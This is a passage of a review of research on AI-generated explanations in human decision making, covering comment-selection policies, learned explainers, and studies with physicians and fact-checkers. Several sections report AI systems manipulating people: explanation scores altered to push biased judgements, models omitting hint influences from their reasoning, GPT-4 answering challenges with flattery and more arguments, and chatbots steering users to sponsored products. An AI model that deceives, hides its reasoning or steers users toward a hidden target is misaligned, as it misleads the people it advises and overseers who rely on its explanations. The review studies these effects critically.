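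In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked which parts of an explanation matter to people. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its prediction. Such highlights often include words like "this" and "movie", which may have influenced the model but give a reader no useful information. The researchers collected people's opinions on which words were relevant, trained a model to predict such opinions for new words, and greyed out the highlights that people would probably find irrelevant.

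The first of their two studies had 118 participants in three groups. A control group saw the ordinary highlights, and the other two groups gave their own opinions before starting. These two groups were not significantly more accurate than the control group and found the task more mentally demanding, probably because of the extra work. People who criticised the AI's highlights marked about 52 different relevant words on average, while those who picked words from scratch found only 11. Most of those 11 were positive, so the resulting filter did little to improve the highlights in negative reviews.

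The second study had 161 participants and used the pooled opinions of people from the first, so participants didn't have to supply their own. The AI was wrong on half the reviews. The results were much better when the researchers drew the reviews at random. The first row below is calculated from the second and third, and d′ (discrimination) and c (readiness to accept) are calculated from the first two.

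| Randomly drawn reviews | All highlights | Selected highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| d′ | 1.66 | 2.14 |
| c | −0.69 | −0.59 |

With the filter, people became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but their general readiness to agree with the AI hardly changed. Lai and colleagues attribute this to which words the filter left highlighted. The share of highlighted words that supported the true answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5% when the AI was wrong and barely changed when it was right. The filter added knowledge that the AI lacked about which words people take as signs of an opinion, without calculating any target decision.

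The result is less robust than it looks in the table. Each group had only about 40 people, and on a fixed set of 20 reviews the same method brought no gain and possibly a slight loss. Most mistakes in that set came from two reviews, so Lai and colleagues consider the set unrepresentative. The approach also depends on readers judging relevance well, which is a safe assumption for film reviews but much less so for reoffending.

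### Learning from results while people work

A policy can also learn by trial and error. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) trained one this way on Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the clues appear word by word and players try to answer before their opponents. Players always saw an AI's current best guess. For each question, the policy chose one of twenty combinations of extras: other likely answers, highlighted clues, similar past questions, and advice on whether to answer now.

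Their method belongs to a family called bandits, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines has to divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Likewise, the system has to try some combinations it knows little about to find out whether they help. It predicts each combination's score from the question, the AI's confidence and the player's record, and favours combinations whose predicted score is high or still uncertain. Earlier correct answers score higher, with 0.3 for one given halfway through a question and only 0.05 for one at the end.

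Twenty expert players answered 144 questions. They did best when shown only selected explanations, scoring higher than players who saw every explanation and higher than the AI playing alone. Twenty crowdworkers answered 60 questions each. For them, selection was only slightly better than showing everything, and it brought their scores about level with the AI's. Each condition had only a handful of players, and Feng and Boyd-Graber compare average scores without significance tests.

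The experiment also shows how slowly such a system learns. At first it favoured the list of other likely answers, perhaps because that was easiest to understand. It took about 60 questions to settle on highlighted clues as the most useful extra, which matched an earlier study. For someone who uses an aid twice a month, that would take years. The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, which a court can't supply when it is predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years.

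*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (2023) describes a bandit called Ardent that is closer to the policy of Li and colleagues. It estimates how strongly each source of explanations moves people towards a target action in a given kind of case, learning only from their final choices. It then shows the most convincing explanation first and continues down the list while the person asks for more. Letting the reader decide when to stop is appealing, but a fixed ranking can't represent a comment that helps only after another. In the worked example, Ardent would show A, B and C in that order and end at 0.65, unless the reader stopped earlier.

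### Choosing how much help to give

Some cases may call for no explanation, or even no recommendation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a policy that chooses among four kinds of help: none, help on request, an explanation alone, or a recommendation with an explanation. People had to pick suitable exercises for fictitious characters. The researchers first collected data from 142 people who got the four kinds of help largely at random. They then applied Q-learning, which repeatedly updates a table of estimates:

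Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of giving help of kind a in situation s, which includes facts such as how uncertain the AI is and how much the person enjoys effortful thinking. The reward is r, for example 1 for a correct answer. The situation at the next question is s′, and the maximum is over the kinds of help a′ available there. The step size α controls how far each observation moves the estimate, and γ sets the weight of later rewards.

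Buçinca and colleagues set γ to zero to maximise accuracy, so that only the current answer counted. They set it to 0.99 to maximise what people learned about exercise, because learning shows up only in a later test. Their policy can take later cases into account, whereas Li and colleagues' method looks ahead only to later comments within the same case.

The accuracy policy mostly gave a recommendation with an explanation when the AI was right and no help when it was wrong. In an experiment with 316 people, it beat always giving a recommendation and explanation, both for people who enjoy effortful thinking (p = 0.0003) and for those who don't (p = 0.01). With the policy, people who enjoy effortful thinking were 75% accurate, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the simulated AI alone, so the policy achieved complementarity. In a second experiment with 964 people, it also beat every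 fixed or random form of help.

The learning policy was less successful. It taught significantly more than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only to people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a short test gives too weak a signal and that none of the four kinds of help teaches reliably.

This is stronger evidence than the Quizbowl study offers, and withholding advice that is likely to be bad is a simpler idea than choosing among comments. But it works only if the system can tell, at least roughly, when the advisor is wrong. Language models often report high confidence in wrong answers, as GPT-5 did on the law-school questions in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, and a policy that relied on these confidence figures would withhold advice in the wrong cases.

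### Looking for information people have missed

The policies described so far all learn from what people do after seeing an explanation, but another approach starts from the decisions people make without one. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes to measure how much better an ideal decision-maker who knows people's decisions would do if they also knew a given fact about the case. If the fact adds a lot, people are not making full use of it. An explanation could then draw attention to facts that the AI's predictions already take into account but people underuse.

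*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) turns this into a score for each feature. It adapts SHAP, which normally divides a prediction among the features, to divide up the value of the information that the prediction adds to the person's own decision. A feature that strongly affected the AI's prediction can therefore have a high SHAP score but a low score here if people had already weighed it properly. This addresses the main weakness of LIME's order.

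Guo and colleagues suggest first having a sample of people decide without explanations, then choosing explanations that contain the information those people missed. They tested this reasoning on two earlier experiments. In one, where people judged the sentiment of reviews, nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to the information people already had, so the calculation would have correctly predicted that the explanations would not help. In the other, where people tried to spot deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions.

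These measures have an advantage over a learned model of the reader, because a comment can't score well merely by being persuasive. But they calculate what an ideal decision-maker would gain from a comment. Real readers may ignore or misunderstand the most informative comment, and only data on how they respond can reveal that. A sensible design would probably use these measures to find comments worth reading and a learned model of the reader to find those that people can use.

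### Training the writer instead

A selection policy can only choose from what the language model has already written. If none of GPT-4's eight comments on a defendant is useful, the best policy shows none of them. Shu and colleagues trained the language model itself to write more useful text.

One simulator was trained on 21,263 decisions by 2,452 volunteers, who had judged whether posts were AI-written with the help of hints such as "look for informal emotive language". Given a post and a hint, it predicts what share of people will call the post AI-written. It predicted individual decisions correctly 71.0% of the time. No such model could have exceeded 72.9% on this data, because people disagree about the same post and hint.

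The simulator then replaced people in training. For each post, the language model wrote eight sets of hints, the simulator estimated how many readers would answer correctly with each set, and training made the better sets more likely. Shu and colleagues reward predicted human decisions that match the true answer, which they knew for every training post, whereas Li and colleagues reward those that match the calculated target. Using the true answer avoids the double counting described above, but it limits training to tasks with many solved examples. The trained model must still work out which answer its hints should support on a new post.

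The 63.7% accuracy with trained hints, mentioned earlier, comes from a randomised test with 693 people. The comparison groups got hints from models trained in other ways. One of these models was trained on an AI judge's choices between pairs of hints, and people who read its hints scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing. When the author was a machine, the judge had preferred hints that pointed to a human author over 83% of the time. Every group got hints, so the test shows that the training behind the 63.7% result is better than the alternatives, but not how much the hints help compared with reading the post alone.

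Another comparison used the same procedure but replaced the volunteers with a language model. This substitution would make any of these methods much faster, since collecting human decisions took four months. However, readers of the resulting hints were right 55.1% of the time, so most of the improvement disappeared. The simulated volunteers had been right 76.4% of the time, while the real ones were close to chance, which made the model a poor guide to which hints would help people who can't already spot AI writing.

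## Does choosing what people see inform them or steer them?

Li and colleagues' selection policy showed people very different comments depending on its target decision. A comment supports the advisor if it points towards the recommended answer, for example by linking a professional occupation to a high income when the forest has predicted one. The table gives the share of the policy's chosen comments that supported the advisor.

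| Cases | Income, first comment | Income, all comments | Reoffending, first comment | Reoffending, all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target agreed with the advisor | 66% | 64% | 64% | 69% |
| Target differed from the advisor | 5% | 11% | 23% | 15% |
| Advisor was right | 59% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| Advisor was wrong | 25% | 21% | 38% | 37% |

When the forest predicted an income above $50,000 and the target was also "above", the policy most often picked comments on having a professional occupation, being male and working in the private sector. When the target was "below", it most often picked comments on being younger than the median, being divorced and having less schooling than the median.

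A critic could call this advocacy, because the system calculates an answer before showing any comments and then shows mostly those that lead to it. Each comment may be reasonable, but the reader doesn't know why the system chose it over others. Unlike an ordinary one-sided explanation, which at least supports a recommendation on the screen, these comments may support an answer the reader never sees.

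In the policy's defence, any short explanation leaves something out, and here the omissions often helped. When the forest predicted an income wrongly, only 21% of the comments the policy chose supported the prediction, so people who got bad advice mostly read reasons to doubt it.

### Why not just state the target?

If the system has calculated a better answer than the advisor's, it could display that answer. None of the groups in these experiments saw the target decision, so the experiments don't show whether the selected comments achieve anything that a plain second recommendation would not.

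The first-comment figures give a rough idea of how good that second recommendation would have been, because each case has only one first comment. Assume that the share of supporting comments depends only on whether the target agrees with the advisor. The target must then have agreed with about 88.5% of the forest's right income predictions, since

0.885 × 66 + 0.115 × 5 = 59

By the same reasoning, it agreed with about 33% of the wrong ones. As the forest was right 76% of the time, the target was right on about

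0.76 × 88.5 + 0.24 × 67 = 83%

of the income cases. For reoffending the same calculation gives about 66%, compared with 62% for the forest. These estimates leave out any case where the policy showed nothing, and they magnify rounding errors in the table. They do suggest that the target was a better advisor than the forest, and also that the policy steered people towards the wrong answer in about a third of the reoffending cases.

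Showing the target openly to another group would help to distinguish between explanations of the policy's success. If this group decided as well as the people who read the selected comments, the benefit would come from the target, and the comments would only be a slow way to convey it. If the comments worked better, they might have made people think, or people might resist a recommendation more than they resist an argument.

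To tell whether the comments inform people or merely steer them, researchers would have to look at the cases where the target was wrong. Informative comments should move people less towards a wrong target than towards a right one, because readers can weigh the comments against the rest of the profile. If the comments merely steer, they should work about equally well in both cases. Li and colleagues split the comments by whether the advisor was right, but they do not split people's decisions by whether the target was right. They could probably make that comparison with their existing data.

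Li and colleagues reply that the comments prompt people to reflect on the case and on the advice, and that decisions improved. The improvement is real, but it cannot show whether the comments inform people or steer them. Decisions will improve if people think harder, but also if a fairly accurate system leads people to its answer without their thinking any harder.

### The same method with a harmful target

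Li and colleagues say their method can do harm as well as good. They give the example of someone setting a target that is unfair to a particular group of defendants, so that judges see mainly comments that favour harsher decisions.

Two of the researchers had already tested something similar in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024). They used the same income and reoffending tasks and added two in which people judged whether a text was biased or toxic. The explanations were feature scores, like those from LIME and SHAP, with no generated prose. Li and Yin first trained a model to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the scores. They then started with random scores and adjusted them slightly, up to 100 times, to make the target decision more likely. A penalty was meant to keep the total of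 the scores consistent with the recommendation. The method needed no access to the advisor, so the finished scores did not describe how the advisor worked.

When the target was harmful, the altered scores pushed people to say that men earned more than $50,000 and women less, or that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Everyone saw the same predictions from the advisor. On both the income and reoffending tasks, people who saw the altered scores had a significantly larger gap between groups in false positives, such as wrong predictions that someone would reoffend, than people who saw real LIME or SHAP scores. On the biased-text task, the gap in false negatives grew instead. The effect on toxic texts was marginal.

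When the target was benign and calculated as in the later study, people were significantly more accurate with the altered scores than with LIME or SHAP scores on every task except toxic texts, where they were already right over 80% of the time. The same procedure improved decisions or made them less fair, depending on the target. Selecting comments gives a designer less freedom than inventing scores, because the policy can only use what GPT-4 has written. But GPT-4 had written arguments on both sides of most cases, which probably gives the designer enough freedom to steer people.

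Li and colleagues recommend preventing misuse by protecting the system from intruders, restricting access to data on how people respond to explanations, and monitoring decisions for unusual patterns. The first two measures protect against outsiders, but not against an organisation that chooses a self-serving target for its own decision aid, such as an insurer that wants its staff to reject more claims.

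### Do the reasons have to be true?

GPT-4 wrote its comments without access to the forest's workings, so even without a selection policy they could have been faithful only by chance. In the instructions, the researchers gave greater trust as the study's aim. They also described the mission as critical to the whole of society, which they added as an emotional stimulus.

Li and colleagues argue that it often doesn't matter whether the comments reflect how the forest reached its prediction. The comments are meant to draw attention to the important facts of a case, and they can do that however the forest used those facts. There may also be no single true explanation to report, since methods such as LIME and SHAP can explain the same prediction differently. If people make better decisions, the advisor's exact reasoning may not matter. Li and Yin's results support this argument, because invented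 scores led to more accurate decisions than scores calculated from the advisor's behaviour.

Li and colleagues also suggest that a recommendation is more likely to be sound if a language model can justify it convincingly. This is doubtful because, in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rated explained answers as almost equally well justified whether the answers were right or wrong.

Unfaithful reasons can do harm beyond the decision at hand, because someone who reads them for months may form a false picture of how the advisor works and then misjudge when to rely on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and add that the comments could "sugarcoat" wrong recommendations or hide a bias in the advisor. Suppose a forest had learned to rate Black defendants as riskier. The profiles include race, but a policy could show only the comments on the charge and on earlier crimes. A judge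 who read those would see an ordinary argument for high risk. The judge's decisions might even become more accurate on average while the bias went unnoticed. A defendant who appealed would be arguing against reasons that had played no part in the prediction.

Readers need to know an advisor's true reasons to decide whether to keep using it or to challenge it, even if, as Fok and Weld argue, those reasons hardly matter for a single decision.

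Asking the advisor for its reasons may help, but not reliably. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put hints into questions and checked whether 11 models mentioned them in their step-by-step reasoning. Across more than 9,000 test cases, the models almost never did so unprompted, although they acknowledged the hints when asked directly. Hints that appealed to the user's preferences influenced answers most often, yet the models mentioned them least often. Telling the models to report every hint worked, but it also led them to report hints that did not exist and made their answers less accurate.

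*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that, on average, a model's explanations of its own answers help other language models predict its behaviour, though the benefit was smallest on moral dilemmas. About 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% from two very small models, were highly misleading, meaning they led every predicting model to the wrong conclusion. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can describe a model's usual behaviour well and still omit an unusual influence on a particular answer. Neither result applies to GPT-4's comments on the forest, which explain another system's predictions.

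### Do people notice?

People seem to be poor at spotting unfaithful explanations. Li and Yin's participants rated altered scores about as useful, transparent, understandable and trustworthy as real ones, whether the target was harmful or benign. This doesn't prove that nobody noticed, because each person saw only one kind of explanation and the researchers did not ask whether anything looked odd. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports that people who read a model's written reasoning also misjudge which steps depended on which. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) shows how researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful without relying on readers, by measuring which concepts in a question change a model's answer most and comparing them with the concepts its explanation mentions.

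Explanations can also contain false claims about the world. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and people could revise their answer. Some saw only the label, while others also saw a reason, which the researchers had generated by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers deliberately made some of the labels wrong.

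Wrong labels from an AI system, given without explanations, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation strengthened both effects, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points (p = 0.009) and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72 (p = 0.0001).

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because the deceptive ones changed people's ratings more. That comparison was not preregistered, and the difference may have a simpler cause. On a scale of 1 to 5, someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

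People who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly less affected by the deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when the label did not follow from the reasons given, but the researchers found no such effect for true headlines.

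Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This would help less when the choice of which comments to show misleads the reader. The comment "Being divorced makes a high income less likely" contains no faulty step to spot, because the problem lies in the comments that were left out.

People can ask a language model about what it has left out, but it may answer a challenge with more arguments for its first answer. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers, including Dell'Acqua, recorded 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics in its favour. Further questions brought apologies,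 flattery and assurances of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. If consultants persisted, the replies combined appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that large amounts of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the model, GPT-4, dates from 2023 and that the business case may have no correct answer. If it has none, defending a recommendation against a sceptical questioner can be reasonable. His objection has force, because classifying the model's tactics cannot show that its persistence was wrong or that consultants would have decided better without it. The study is still a good reason not to treat the advisor's replies as an independent check. They selected material for one side, much as a policy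 with a target decision would, even though nobody had given GPT-4 a target.

People's later satisfaction is not a reliable check either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose books, some with an AI that steered them towards sponsored ones. The people it actively persuaded were as likely as the others to keep their book rather than take a dollar. After they learned about the persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. The sponsored books may have been just as good, in which case the steering did these readers little harm. But when a decision has a right answer, such as whether someone will reoffend, satisfaction is much weaker evidence that the person chose well.

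### Telling people about the selection

Disclosure is the most obvious safeguard, and its content seems to matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared an unlabelled chatbot with two kinds of notice. One was the European Commission's official badge for AI-generated content. The other told people that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion" and would use facts, evidence and expert opinions to do so. The study found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used similar warnings. A general one said that language models may present information selectively, and a more specific one also told people which side the model had been instructed to argue for.

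Weaker notices may do little to protect people from persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* concludes that labels modelled on those of online shops appear insufficient. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised decision support, cites evidence that disclosure alone may not be enough when the persuasion is personalised.

A warning that works can also reduce useful influence. Suppose that selected comments move 10 people in 100 to the target, whether it is right or wrong. If the target is right 83% of the time, the comments add 8.3 correct decisions and remove 1.7, a net gain of 6.6. A warning that halved the comments' influence in every case would also halve that gain. If the target were harmful, the same warning would prevent half of the damage. Readers do not know which kind of target they face, so a warning is most useful if it helps them judge the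 comments rather than just resist them.

Warnings can also lower people's opinions of the system. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that flagged manipulative tactics significantly reduced how far people's beliefs shifted. It also lowered their ratings of the AI as ethical (by 0.85 standard deviations), reliable (0.78) and capable (0.52). Lower ratings are appropriate for a manipulative chatbot but may be undeserved for a well-meant decision aid. Trust in AI in general fell whether or not people had seen the flags.

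An honest notice for a selection policy would have to read something like "We chose these comments because they are likely to lead you to answer 'below $50,000'." Disclosing the hidden target this way would make it an open recommendation, and Li and colleagues' experiments did not include a version of the aid that made one. Nobody has yet tested such a notice on a decision aid of this kind.

### Unseen comments, other explainers and audits

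An aid could also let people open the comments that the policy left out. *Annie, Are You Okay?* similarly suggests showing an unpersonalised version of advice beside the personalised one. This takes little effort and makes the selection visible, but most people may not look. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never opened a source.

Leaving the choice entirely to readers can also cost accuracy. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies a policy that decides whether to reveal supporting information at all, based on

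value of showing = expected error without the information − expected error with it

With a limited budget, the best rule is to show the information wherever this value exceeds a threshold. In two user studies, people and AI together could do better when the policy decided what to reveal than when people chose, although the advantage varied between tasks. The rule is designed to reduce mistakes and doesn't calculate a target for each case, so it has less room to push people toward an answer than a policy that picks arguments for one answer. It still depends on a good estimate of how people will err.

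Li and colleagues propose consulting several language models so that readers see more than one interpretation of a recommendation. They did not test this, and the closest evidence, from the experiments with debates and two-sided text, is mixed. Several explainers would help only if readers saw what each one wrote. A selection policy that chose from their combined output would just have more arguments for its target. Walsh recommends separate "judge agents" that criticise another model's output, and advises people to check facts outside the chat. The article reports no test of either remedy, though checking elsewhere at least avoids relying on the system in question.

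The evidence for auditing decisions is more direct. Li and Yin's participants gave the altered explanations normal ratings, and the harm appeared only when the researchers compared error rates between groups. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends measuring influence by how far people move from their first judgement, and reporting this alongside their trust. An organisation using a selection policy could record the target and the chosen comments for every case. An outside auditor could then check how often the targets were right, whether they disadvantaged some groups, and how often people followed the wrong ones.

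## Do the findings hold for experts, practised users and real work?

Most of the experiments described so far used paid online workers or students, who spent about an hour or less on questions whose answers affected nobody. Researchers often chose cases so that the advisor was right between 50% and 76% of the time. Jain and colleagues also criticise much of this research for relying on single sessions and stylised tasks, such as predicting incomes or reoffending.

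These conditions distort the results in different directions. Someone with little at stake may accept advice that a professional would check, which makes overreliance look worse than it is at work. Frequent errors probably make it look milder, because they keep people alert. Most participants also had little knowledge to check an explanation against, unlike specialists.

### Fact-checkers with practice

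Jain and colleagues ran a third wave of their sentence-checking experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. This wave had four conditions, with an average of 471 people in each. Individual raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave.

On the doubtful sentences, the display with search results and quotes, which had been the most useful before, made no detectable difference (p = 0.647). The display with quotes, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence figure now made people significantly less accurate than no help (p = 0.004). In the regression, the odds of a correct answer were about 27% lower with this display. A rater who would be right 75% of the time without help would be right about 69% of the time with it.

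Simple deference would be enough to produce a loss of that size. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the doubtful sentences. If a rater who is right on 75% of them adopts the AI's verdict on four in ten, regardless of its quality, their accuracy becomes

0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 60.5 = 69.2%

Deferring in this way does less harm to a less skilled rater, and it helps one who is worse than the AI. The same display can therefore help beginners but harm them once they become more skilled.

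Practice may not explain all of the improvement between waves, because better raters may have been more likely to come back. The comparison between displays doesn't have this weakness, since all the conditions ran at the same time. Routing, with practised raters voting unaided on the doubtful sentences and the AI deciding the rest, was still more accurate than the AI alone (90.3% compared with 87.7%).

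### Screening proposals for a competition

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a real screening task. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, had to decide which entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge deserved a closer look. The researchers asked 228 people to screen 48 of the entries. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and the rest also read GPT-4's reasons. According to a UMass Amherst seminar notice, there were 3,002 pairs of screener and entry in total.

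Press reports in 2026 described a paper with the same number of evaluators, the same three conditions and the same partner, so the paper almost certainly continues this experiment. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, calls all 228 evaluators experienced, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute counts 72 experts and 156 non-expert community screeners, so the experiment only partly tests professional judgement.

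Decisions were judged against the views of a panel of four experts. According to the passages that Wright quotes, recommendations without reasons improved decisions, and recommendations with reasons did not. People who read the reasons were particularly likely to follow advice to reject, and they turned down more entries that the panel would have advanced. The paper's explanation is that "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification", where a productive override essentially means correcting a wrong recommendation.

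*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, reports that people working alone agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time, while both groups that saw its advice, with or without reasons, agreed roughly 75% of the time. If those figures are right, the reasons can't have made people much more deferential overall. If people agreed more with GPT-4's rejections, they must have agreed less with its recommendations to pass an idea, unless rounding hides a difference. The reasons may mainly have made people more willing to reject ideas, which is bad for a competition looking for unusual ones. According to Okoone, the researchers think such caution could be useful in fraud detection or compliance work.

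*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a 2025 conference paper by the same team, reported that both groups with AI did better than people alone, whereas the 2026 coverage reports a gain only for the group without reasons. A significant gain in only one group doesn't show that the two groups differ. The accounts agree that reasons brought no improvement over the bare recommendation. The panel's opinion is also not a measure of actual success, and nobody yet knows which of the rejected projects would have worked.

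### Does medical knowledge protect people from wrong advice?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave the same kinds of help to members of the public and to primary care physicians. The 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They were shown an image classifier's predictions, which were right for ten of the twelve. With each prediction, people also saw a confidence figure, a heatmap, similar pictures with the same label, or a written explanation from a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

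| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of the four displays, the written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, when it was significantly more harmful than the confidence figure (p = 0.035). The explanation still had the highest average because the classifier was right five times out of six, but the four displays did not differ significantly overall. If these effects stayed the same, the explanation would have a lower average than the confidence figure only if the classifier were right on fewer than about 58% of the photographs.

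The 153 physicians had a much harder task. They typed their three most likely diagnoses for each photograph, from hundreds of possible skin conditions. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction with a confidence figure raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two gains could easily be chance. Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

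That conclusion needs caution, because the accuracy of physicians who are right on about one photograph in nine can't fall much. Xu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and gave the same task to 320 medical students, who were more often "deferential". But the study classed people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, so someone with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI completely would still be classed as deferential about three times in four. The measure therefore partly reflects how much people know about skin disease rather than how readily they defer.

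Physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). This can help even a doctor whose diagnoses don't improve to know when to refer a patient.

### Errors planted in the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more direct test. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

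Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if scores on the others were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. Physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did.

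The trial measured how much worse participants did with flawed advice than with flawless advice. It had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped to some extent. The trial didn't separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the reasoning that came with them.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

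Sources might give doctors a better way to catch errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to what it found. In their study, 46 physicians, nearly all with specialist training completed, each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and gave a final answer.

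Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they switched depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

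Chanda and colleagues emphasise the 15 cases in which a physician gave up a right answer because a citation seemed to support a wrong one. These cases qualify the encouraging results for sources in the experiments by Kim and Jain and their colleagues. The physicians had read the citations closely enough to rate each one, but a genuine quote can still mislead, for example if it concerns a different group of patients.

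The figures don't prove that the citations caused the switching. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise how well citations supported the answers, and a physician who already found an answer plausible may have rated its citations more highly, despite instructions to judge the two separately. No group saw CORA's answers without citations. A better test would attach different citations to the same wrong answer and compare how many physicians accept it.

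In the same data, even where physicians saw no support, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 cases in which either it or the physician, but not both, had the right answer. Physicians mostly kept their own answers in these cases, so they avoided 23 errors but missed 33 chances to correct their own. The counts also imply that CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the 736 questions the physicians answered, about five points more than the physicians who used it. Physicians did better with CORA than alone, but they did not achieve complementarity, because CORA alone did better still.

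### A favourable result from radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that explanations help specialists. In this experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group had no help. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

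Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little explanation (p = 0.040). Radiologists who saw the ranked list were not significantly more accurate than those without help.

However, the instructions that produced the different formats also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. It was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so the one extra correct case in 20 could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The advantage remained significant in a regression on all the cases that adjusted for whether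 GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = 0.016).

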